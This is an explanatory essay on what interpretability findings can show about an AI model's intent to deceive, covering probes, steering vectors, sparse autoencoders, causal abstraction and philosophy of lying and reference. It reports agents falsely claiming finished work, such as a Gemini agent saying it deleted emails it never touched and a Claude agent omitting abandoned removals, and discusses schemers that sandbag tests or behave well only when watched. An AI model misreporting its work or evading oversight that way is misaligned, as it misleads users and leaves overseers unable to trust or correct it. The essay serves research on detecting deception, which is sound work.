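# When can we say that an AI model represents an intent to deceive?

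## What is being claimed when someone says that a model represents deception?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes give people false information. Researchers in interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model while it runs, sometimes report finding deception there. The finding may be a pattern of internal numbers that appears when the model gives a false answer, or a component that the researchers label "deception". The sentence "the model represents deception" can mean quite different things, and evidence for a modest reading may not support a more alarming one.

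Take an everyday chore. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, set AI agents to work in simulated apps and compared what each agent told its user with the record of what it had done. In one task Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail inbox. It ran out of its allowance of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The researchers also fed transcripts of such runs to a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained simple classifiers on that model's internal numbers to pick out the transcripts with deceptive reports. Suppose that one of these classifiers responds to the email transcript, and an onlooker concludes that "the model represents deception". The onlooker could mean any of four things:

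1. The model's internal numbers carry information about deception. Someone who has the numbers can predict, better than by guessing, whether the text involves deception.
2. The model has an internal state whose content is deception. It keeps track of deception as a subject, as it might while processing a spy novel.
3. The model says something that it takes to be false.
4. The model intends to mislead its listener.

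In the email case, the classifier reads GLM-4.7-Flash, which is the wrong model for claims 3 and 4. GLM-4.7-Flash had no inbox to clean or user to mislead, and it processed the transcript much as a reader would. A response from the classifier supports claim 1 about GLM-4.7-Flash, and perhaps claim 2, but it is not direct evidence of what Gemini believed or intended. The training labels don't establish intent either. An AI judge assigned them by checking each report against the record, and Zhang and colleagues state that the judgment concerns observable reporting, not the agent's subjective intent. They suggest that models with high rates of deceptive reports may simply be quicker to claim success for actions they only intended or half finished.

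### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring token or one drawn at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, and the model repeats the computation on the lengthened text. The model computes the scores after passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which appears often in this research, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers.

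*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the text so far determines the state of a model with fixed parameters. This makes claim 1 easy to satisfy. If a transcript records zero deletions and also reports complete success, the text already contains the contradiction, and it would be surprising if the activations held no trace of it. A successful classifier also shows that the trace has a simple form.

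Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The commonest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for examples labelled "deceptive" and low for examples labelled "honest". The weights form a fixed direction, and computing $w \cdot x$ measures an activation along it.

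Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used an even simpler method to find a direction in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, while others contained only an incentive to deceive. Luikham subtracted the average activations for honest answers from the average for deceptive answers to get a direction, $d$. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations while the model writes, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha d$, is called steering. Adding the direction from the instructed cases raised fabrication in answers to the incentive-only prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 on a 100-point scale, as scored by another model. Subtracting it lowered fabrication to 1.3. The direction therefore has a causal influence on the answers, but this doesn't show whether it amounts to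 an intention or only pushes the model to make up details.

Both methods need examples that somebody has already sorted into deceptive and honest. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a very large set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of its contribution to the activation $x$. Training penalises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ as well as the sum of the strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The components are called features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and their sum accounted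 for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to lying and deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which uses a related method, lists features with labels such as "deception and perception", "confidentiality and secrecy" and "reveal". A feature labelled as deception could respond to a newspaper report about a fraud as well as to an actual fraud. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer too much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

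### A state and what it is about

The word "feature" is ambiguous. It sometimes refers to something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes to something in the world, such as a bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the content, which is what that state represents. In the bridge example, the vehicle is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and the content is a bridge in San Francisco.

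It is easy to confuse representing deception with being deceptive. A model's internal state can do the first without the second, just as the word "poison" on a bottle is not poisonous. For example, a model that summarises a spy novel has to keep track of who is deceiving whom, so it may represent deception throughout while writing an honest summary.

The distinction also separates claim 1 from claim 2. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they do not represent the age to the tree, because the tree does not use them as a record. Williams and colleagues explain that a representation, in the philosophers' sense, has the function of encoding information about something and thereby guiding behaviour. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a successful probe is not enough to establish a representation.

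Claim 4 also requires a particular attitude towards the content. Philosophers distinguish a proposition from the attitude that someone takes towards it. Believing that the house is on fire, for example, is different from intending that it should be. The email agent might have had a state with the content "the user will think the emails are gone". That state could be a prediction, the recognition of a misunderstanding to clear up in the next message, or the aim of the report. It supports claim 4 only if it is the aim.

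An intent to deceive need not include the concept of deception. A swindler must believe that the goods are worthless and intend the customer to think otherwise, but he can do both without thinking of it as deception. A feature labeled "deception" might therefore be active in an honest model and inactive in a dishonest one.

### Lying, deceiving, and doing neither

Claims 3 and 4 correspond roughly to lying and deceiving, which philosophers distinguish. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) surveys the definitions. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving doesn't require a statement, since one can deceive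 a thief by packing a bag so that he thinks one is going on holiday. But it does require that someone end up with the false belief, which lying does not.

Lying and deceiving can each occur without the other. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the comrade is somewhere else and wants to mislead them, but by bad luck the comrade is there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, but he deceived nobody about where the man was.

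Someone can also try to deceive without saying anything false. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied, but she is trying to deceive John, and she succeeds if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar omission in a report by an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user had asked it for additions and removals on Spotify. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported the additions without mentioning the removals. A detector that looks only for false sentences in the report could miss this.

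The main dispute in this literature is whether every liar intends to deceive. A witness in a murder trial might testify falsely out of fear of the defendant. The evidence is overwhelming, so the witness does not expect the jury to believe the testimony, and does not want them to. The witness only wants to stay alive. The traditional definition requires an intent to deceive, which implies that the witness is not lying, and many people find that hard to accept. Carson (2008), in *Liar Liar*, drops this requirement. On Carson's account, a liar makes a false statement without believing it and promises or guarantees, at least implicitly, that it is true. The witness gives that guarantee by testifying under oath, so the false testimony counts as a lie.

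Mahon is not persuaded, and notes in *Lying and Deception*, a review of Carson's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that Carson also describes warranting as inviting others to believe what one says. It is then unclear how the witness can invite the jury to believe the testimony without intending that they believe it. According to *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, all the reasonable definitions require an insincere statement. But the dispute matters to anyone who reads that a model "lies", because the sentence commits its author only to claim 3 on Carson's definition, but to both claims 3 and 4 on the traditional one.

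Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem by stating which claim they mean. They train probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, and say outright that they do not aim to detect deceptive intent. Such a statement can happen to be true, as Ibbieta's was. One of their tests also shows why someone might want to look inside a model. Two models with different hidden goals both denied having one particular goal, which was honest from one model and a lie from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying.

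Many false statements are neither lies nor deceptions. A person who misremembers a train time and passes it on causes a false belief, but believes the time is right. The counterpart in a language model is ordinary error, including the confident inventions known as hallucinations. Novelists and comedians knowingly write or say false things, but they normally do not want anyone to believe them. They are not lying on the traditional definition, because they do not intend to deceive, or on Carson's, because they do not warrant the truth of what they say. The same is true of a model that writes dialogue for a double agent. "Says" in claim 3 therefore has to mean "puts forward as true", because otherwise the claim would also cover fiction.

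Shkolnikov adds the case of a mindless machine that flips one coin to determine whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and another to determine whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output reads "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." An observer who judged by outputs alone would record a deceitful plan. But the machine never selects the inaccurate report for its effect on anyone's beliefs, and weighting the coins to produce this output more often would not change that.

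AI safety researchers mostly study something narrower than either lying or deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. A failed attempt counts, and no false statement is necessary, so an answer like Mary's can qualify. The definition excludes the frightened witness, a model that hallucinates, and a model that states a known falsehood without aiming to deceive. Some authors prefer a weaker notion for AI systems, which requires only a persistent pattern of misleading output, but Williams and colleagues reply that hoping to detect deception from a model's internals presupposes the stronger notion.

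### Why intent matters, and what could settle it

For many purposes, claim 4 does not matter. The user with the full inbox is no better off if the false report was an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues concede something similar about flattery by chatbots, which can harm vulnerable users by feeding their delusions. Developers can measure flattery in a model's behavior and train against it without first deciding whether the model meant anything by it.

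Strategic deception is harder to handle this way because the model may adapt to the measurement. A model with aims of its own could behave helpfully during testing and act differently after release. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities if it reasoned that a poor score would get it deployed. Smith and colleagues report the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to distinguish by behaviour from a completely honest model. If so, good behaviour would be weak evidence of honesty. This is the reason to seek evidence from inside the model, particularly for claim 4. A probe that tracks the topic of deception would not help much with a model that avoids the topic in conversation.

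Evidence from inside a model may not settle whether the model represents deception, for either of two reasons that are easy to confuse. The question is underdetermined if the available evidence does not show which of several interpretations is correct, and indeterminate if no fact settles which is correct, however much evidence anyone gathers.

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a hat, and two people disagree about whether he is bald. The photograph fits both answers. Still, there is something under the hat, and another photograph might end the argument. So far this is underdetermination. Now the man takes off the hat and reveals thin, patchy hair. The two people count every strand, agree on the number, and go on disagreeing about whether he is bald. Most people would say that there is nothing left to find out, and that the word "bald" has no definite answer to give for this head. That is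 indeterminacy. (A few philosophers insist that "bald" has an exact cut-off which nobody can discover. If they are right, the case was one of underdetermination all along, so it can itself be a matter of dispute which of the two one is facing.)

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every activation at every layer, which no one can do with a human brain. If two researchers have that complete record of a run and still disagree about whether the model intended to mislead its user, more measurements of the same run will not help, but other evidence might. Smith and colleagues recommend placing a model in closely related scenarios and changing what it has reason to believe. For instance, one could tell the email agent that its user can see the deletion log, and check whether the false report disappears. Smith and colleagues also concede that claims about a model's beliefs and goals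 are difficult to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. If these claims are only underdetermined by the existing evidence, a better experiment may settle them. But if they are indeterminate, no experiment can, because there is no fact about whether the model meant to deceive.

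## How many different interpretations can fit the same activations?

Imagine a layer of a tiny network that produces only two numbers, and suppose that for some report they are 3 and 1. A researcher finds that the first number rises with how false a report is, and the second with how much it pleases the user. She describes the activation as three units of falsehood plus one unit of pleasing:

$$(3, 1) = 3 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1)$$

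A colleague measures the same activation along two other directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$(3, 1) = 2 \times (1, 1) + 1 \times (1, -1)$$

The direction (1, 1) raises both falsehood and pleasing, so he calls it "flattering falsehood". The direction (1, −1) raises falsehood and lowers pleasing, so he calls it "unwelcome falsehood". By his account, the activation contains two units of flattering falsehood and one of unwelcome falsehood. Both descriptions add up to the same activation, (3, 1).

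We can't tell who is right by looking at the rest of the network. Suppose the next step multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 2, then adds the results. The researcher gets 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. In her colleague's terms, each unit of flattering falsehood contributes 1 + 2 = 3 and each unit of unwelcome falsehood contributes 1 − 2 = −1. With these weights, he gets 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and his result will match hers for every activation.

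The same holds for activations of any length. Put the new directions into the columns of a matrix $B$. If $B$ is invertible, which means that one can always convert back, then each activation $x$ equals $Bz$ for exactly one list of amounts $z$, and

$$w \cdot x = (B^\top w) \cdot z$$

Steering can't distinguish the two descriptions either, because adding a direction $d$ to $x$ has the same effect as adding $B^{-1}d$ to $z$. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that an invertible translation between two versions of a causal model also translates a causal account of one into a causal account of the other. We therefore can't determine from outputs alone how to divide the activations into parts.

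Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated subjects, so researchers look for other directions. This weakens the objection that the network really contains 3 and 1, and that the colleague's 2 and 1 exist only on paper. Many hope that a sparse autoencoder will find the right directions. *Position* (2026), an audit of the assumptions behind interpretability methods, points out that this assumes the autoencoder recovers the model's true parts "rather than an arbitrary rotation", and that researchers have left the assumption unstated.

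The two colleagues don't really disagree, since each can convert the other's numbers into their own. It would be a more serious problem if two explanations fit equally well but described different computations.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for a computer to try a huge number of explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

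An explanation of this network has to state which simpler logical steps the network performs and which neurons carry them out. Several sets of steps could produce XOR, including "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

One way to search for interpretations is to first find where in the network the computation happens. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR without error. The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They counted an interpretation as consistent if translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and then applying the gate gave the same answer as running the neuron and translating its output. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average,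 for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can be interpreted as several different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND.

The researchers also searched in the opposite order, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could correspond to its intermediate steps. A match passed only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They tried two algorithms on this network, and both had matches that passed, 159 in total.

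As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with the location, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with the recipe. No network had just one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% of networks had just one match for a recipe.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same recipe in different neurons, yet a network could contain the recipe twice, with one copy as a backup. The adding neuron isn't a real contradiction either, because OR and AND are both partial descriptions of a neuron that adds. The task was also very easy. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, so a network that does more seems to allow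 fewer explanations. A language model does much more than these networks, but it is also far larger, and size increases the number. In a bigger network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, the small final section alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Later work found alternatives in real language models too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might present as the explanation of a model's answer and tested every subset of them, in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the statistics of the input, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced different circuits, but they were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven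 choices that an analyst could defend either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

If the different circuits do the same job, a study of deception may be unreliable about which neurons produce a false report, but its claim about what the circuits compute may still hold. If the circuits do different jobs, both claims are in doubt.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained model

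The test that compares changes in an algorithm with changes in neurons comes from a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps and tests whether the network's activity is a more detailed version of it. The algorithm and the network must produce the same outputs, and changing a step in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

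Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied this to sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second. The algorithm then outputs the other person. To check whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions:

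1. Run the algorithm on the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The variable takes the value "second", because Kristi is the giver.
2. Run it on another sentence, such as "Tom and Ana found a pen. Tom gave it to". The variable takes the value "first".
3. Go back to the sentence about Juana and Kristi, but replace "second" with "first". The algorithm now outputs "Kristi".
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network. Record its activations for both sentences at one layer and translate them into new coordinates. Copy the coordinates that stand for the variable from Tom's sentence into Juana's, translate back, and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the network's top choice is now "Kristi".

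The share of successful tests is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The translation in step 4 is an invertible map, usually written $\phi$. The switch from (3, 1) to (2, 1) at the start of this section is a simple linear example of such a map. Researchers don't know in advance which map to use, so they train one to make the tests succeed, which gives them a good deal of freedom.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

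- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one. This is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room to give each step of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

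The theorem covers swaps that use values actual inputs can produce, as in the example. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

The reason behind the theorem is fairly simple. If different inputs always produce different activations, an activation is enough to identify the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, works out the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and places that value in the right coordinates. After a swap, the return translation can supply an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map does the work that the explanation attributes to the network. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued something similar about ordinary physical objects.)

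Suppose two algorithms would write the same reports as the email agent on every input. The first checks how many threads are gone and picks the report that will leave the user satisfied. The second reproduces the usual ending of a finished task. If the network meets the conditions, both algorithms can pass every interchange test, each with its own map. A perfect score for the first algorithm would then be no evidence of an intention.

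The problem also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two larger sizes ever learned to complete the sentences. Yet with a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained model does not solve the task. It is hard to believe that such a model represented who gave what to whom.

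Two further results make the problem less serious. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the network. On another task, accuracy for one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% even with a complicated map, which Sutter and colleagues suspect was still too small. So a fit that exists in principle may be hard to find, and one that researchers do find may fail on new examples.

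### Features that change with size and seed

A sparse autoencoder also has this problem, even though it doesn't start from a proposed algorithm. The features it learns depend on the limit researchers set on their number and on the random weights its training starts from.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which means that it had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

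The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. The parts were incomplete, accounting for about 55% of the variation in the feature directions, but they were informative enough that a language model given descriptions of them could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

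The training objective encourages such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". One with nine features can have a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training penalises activity, so it favours the compound. Similarly, a small autoencoder might have separate features for falsehood and flattery, while a larger one has a single feature for "flattering falsehood".

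Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features when their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. They paired up the features as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions were closely aligned. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared features still had clear meanings, such as country abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature with a plausible label may not appear in another run. An older autoencoder design was more stable, which shows that the figures depend on the method as well as the model.

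But the unstable features may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features turned up either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region along different axes, as the two colleagues did with (3, 1).

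Stability also depends on how many features may be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, about 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with a limit of 256. A few statistics from a single run were enough to rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time.

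Anyone who reports a "deception" feature could therefore check how consistently it appears across runs. A feature that appears in nearly every run is more likely to reflect something in the model than one that appears once. But the "deception" label could still be wrong even if the feature is stable.

### Differences of grain and real conflicts

Much of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because each one depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfectly accurate interpretation of itself, but a useless one. The level also affects what researchers find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied between examples of the same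 task.

Two descriptions differ only in grain if both can be true at once. A city map and a national road map leave out different things, but both can be accurate. "Blue square" and "blue plus square" also differ only in grain, as do the two accounts of (3, 1). Two descriptions conflict if at most one can be true.

In disputes about deception, the proposed interpretations often contradict each other. Suppose someone with access to Gemini's activations finds a pattern that appears just before the agent reports that it has deleted every eligible thread. One interpretation is that the pattern records the true number of deletions, zero, and the model then writes the opposite. Another is that the model has lost track of the number, and the pattern only marks the end of the task and triggers the usual announcement of success. The first interpretation supports the claim that the model said something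 it took to be false, while the second undermines it. Describing the pattern in more detail might show which interpretation is right, but it could not reconcile them.

### Can anything choose between rivals?

One response is to reject the assumption that every network has a single correct decomposition, as Williams and colleagues do. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing, or describe the opening and closing of the ion channels that make it fire, and both descriptions are true. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar attitude, under which researchers can use features for prediction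 and control without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts.

Pluralism is a good answer to the instability of sparse autoencoders. It also suits a company that only wants an alarm, because the company can use a feature that reliably predicts false reports whether or not another seed would have produced it. But pluralism doesn't help with the conflict over the email agent. The two interpretations imply opposite answers to the same question, asked for the same purpose, of whether the model had kept track of the number. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the method of simplification fixed so that differences in either couldn't explain the disagreement.

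A stricter response is to limit which maps researchers may use, most obviously to linear ones. There is some support for this limit. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most complicated map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while linear maps came close to a perfect fit only by the end and followed the model's progress on the task more closely. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and models also seem to store some things nonlinearly, such as the days of the week around a circle. Requiring a map to work on new names and situations is easier to defend, because it catches maps that have memorised their training examples.

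For deception, such limits exclude the most contrived interpretations but leave the plausible ones. Luikham's steering direction might represent an intention to deceive, or it might only push the model to make up details. The direction is already linear, and it worked on prompts of a different kind from those that produced it. Both interpretations concern the same direction, so we cannot choose between them by restricting which maps are permitted. The same is true of any two properties that always occur together in the data.

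Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, address the choice between rivals directly. They start from a real case, in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that could not both be right. Their proposal is to compare explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these especially important for choosing:

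- **Simplicity.** One can count the things that an explanation posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- **Fruitfulness.** This is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they came up with it.
- **Being hard to vary.** A good explanation gets worse if someone tinkers with it. In symbols, no small edit to the explanation $E$ should increase $\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity.

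Virtues such as simplicity can settle some questions about decomposition. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features prevents unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the autoencoder's size. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not identify a single explanation even for their tiny networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be dismissed for using one more neuron than an entirely different one.

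Fruitfulness is more promising for deception. If the email agent learns that its user can see the deletion log, an intention to mislead predicts fewer false reports, while a mere habit predicts little change, even though both explanations fit the original run equally well. The requirement that explanations be hard to vary limits ad hoc additions. If the false report persists, someone could defend the intention explanation by adding that the agent expected the user not to look. That makes the explanation more complex, so the addition is justified only if it also predicts something else.

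The companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) goes further and argues that each model has a unique ideal explanation, stated in terms of its own internal structure. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. This standard rules out an account that gets the right output by the wrong steps. But both descriptions of (3, 1) reproduce the activation exactly, so matching the numbers does not by itself show what they represent, or whether one of them should be called an "intention".

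The remaining rival interpretations make the same predictions about every activation and every experiment. Fruitfulness can't separate them, and simplicity may favour whichever one fits the vocabulary a person already accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of a description relative to a background theory. "The agent meant to mislead its user" is a very short explanation if the background theory already includes meaning to do things. Someone who doubts that language models mean to do anything would first have to define the phrase in terms of activations, and the explanation would no longer be short.

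## Is there always a fact about which interpretation is correct?

Philosophers have long debated how to interpret a person who speaks an unknown language. Some concluded that what such a person means is indeterminate. On that view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there is no unique, correct way to determine what people mean and believe. If that is true of people, there may well be no single correct interpretation of an AI agent that reports deleting emails it never touched.

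### Translating an unknown language

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn a language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions. Speakers agree when a rabbit is there and disagree when one isn't.

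But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts attached to one another, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could apply to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at its present stage. The linguist might point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour the whole rabbit. But the linguist can only ask this after deciding which local expression means "the same". If that expression really means "part of the same animal as", a speaker who is talking about rabbit parts will also say yes. The linguist can therefore keep any of these translations of "gavagai" by changing how other expressions are translated.

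Quine later gave a general method for constructing such alternatives, using proxy functions. A proxy function pairs each object with a different one, its proxy. For example, the proxy of a rabbit might be the whole universe apart from that rabbit. In the new interpretation, every name refers to the proxy of the thing it used to name, and every predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. "Flopsy is a rabbit" now means that the universe minus Flopsy is the universe minus a rabbit. The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances as before.

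Quine's argument shows that what speakers say and agree to in various circumstances isn't enough evidence to settle what individual words refer to. He drew the stronger conclusion that there is no fact about what they refer to, because he thought nothing beyond speakers' dispositions to behave could make one translation right. Someone who thinks that brain states or causal history also matter can accept the rabbit example but conclude only that behaviour doesn't settle what the word refers to.

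All these translations also agree about when each whole sentence is true. Quine believed that acceptable translations could differ even about this, but his claim concerns a whole language at once, and examples tend to be artificial. This limit on the disagreement matters for deception because a user who wants to know whether an agent lied about deleting emails will not care whether its word "email" refers to emails or to stages of emails.

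### Shuffling what words refer to

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument is similar, but it only shuffles the objects that are already there. Suppose that the world contains three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann lied, and in doing so she misled Bob. Nobody else lied or misled anyone. Now replace Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Ann in everything that the words refer to:

| Expression | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
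|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | Carol |
| "Carol" | Carol | Ann |
| "lied" | Ann | Bob |
| "misled" | Ann to Bob | Bob to Carol |

"Ann lied" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to Bob and "lied" now applies to Bob. "Carol lied" is still false, because "Carol" refers to Ann and "lied" no longer applies to her. "Ann misled Bob" is true in both columns, and so is "Someone lied". In general, if $\pi$ is the shuffle, $a$ is the thing named and $F$ is the set of things that a predicate applies to, then

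$$a \in F \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \pi(a) \in \pi(F)$$

Every sentence in this language keeps its truth value, however long it is. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises Putnam's version, in which the word "cat" might refer to cherries. Putnam also showed how to choose the references so that each sentence is true in the same possible situations as before.

In *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam argued against the view that there is a determinate relation between words and pieces of a mind-independent world. He did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. The argument shows that the truth values of sentences don't fix such a relation. To conclude that nothing fixes it, one must also assume that an interpretation only has to make the right sentences true.

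An obvious objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this causal theory is just more theory. It adds sentences containing "cause" and "refer", and one can reinterpret those words too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands what a constraint is. An acceptable interpretation must conform to the constraint, not just make the sentence stating it true. If cats really have to cause the use of "cat", the cherry interpretation fails, whatever anyone's word "cause" refers to.

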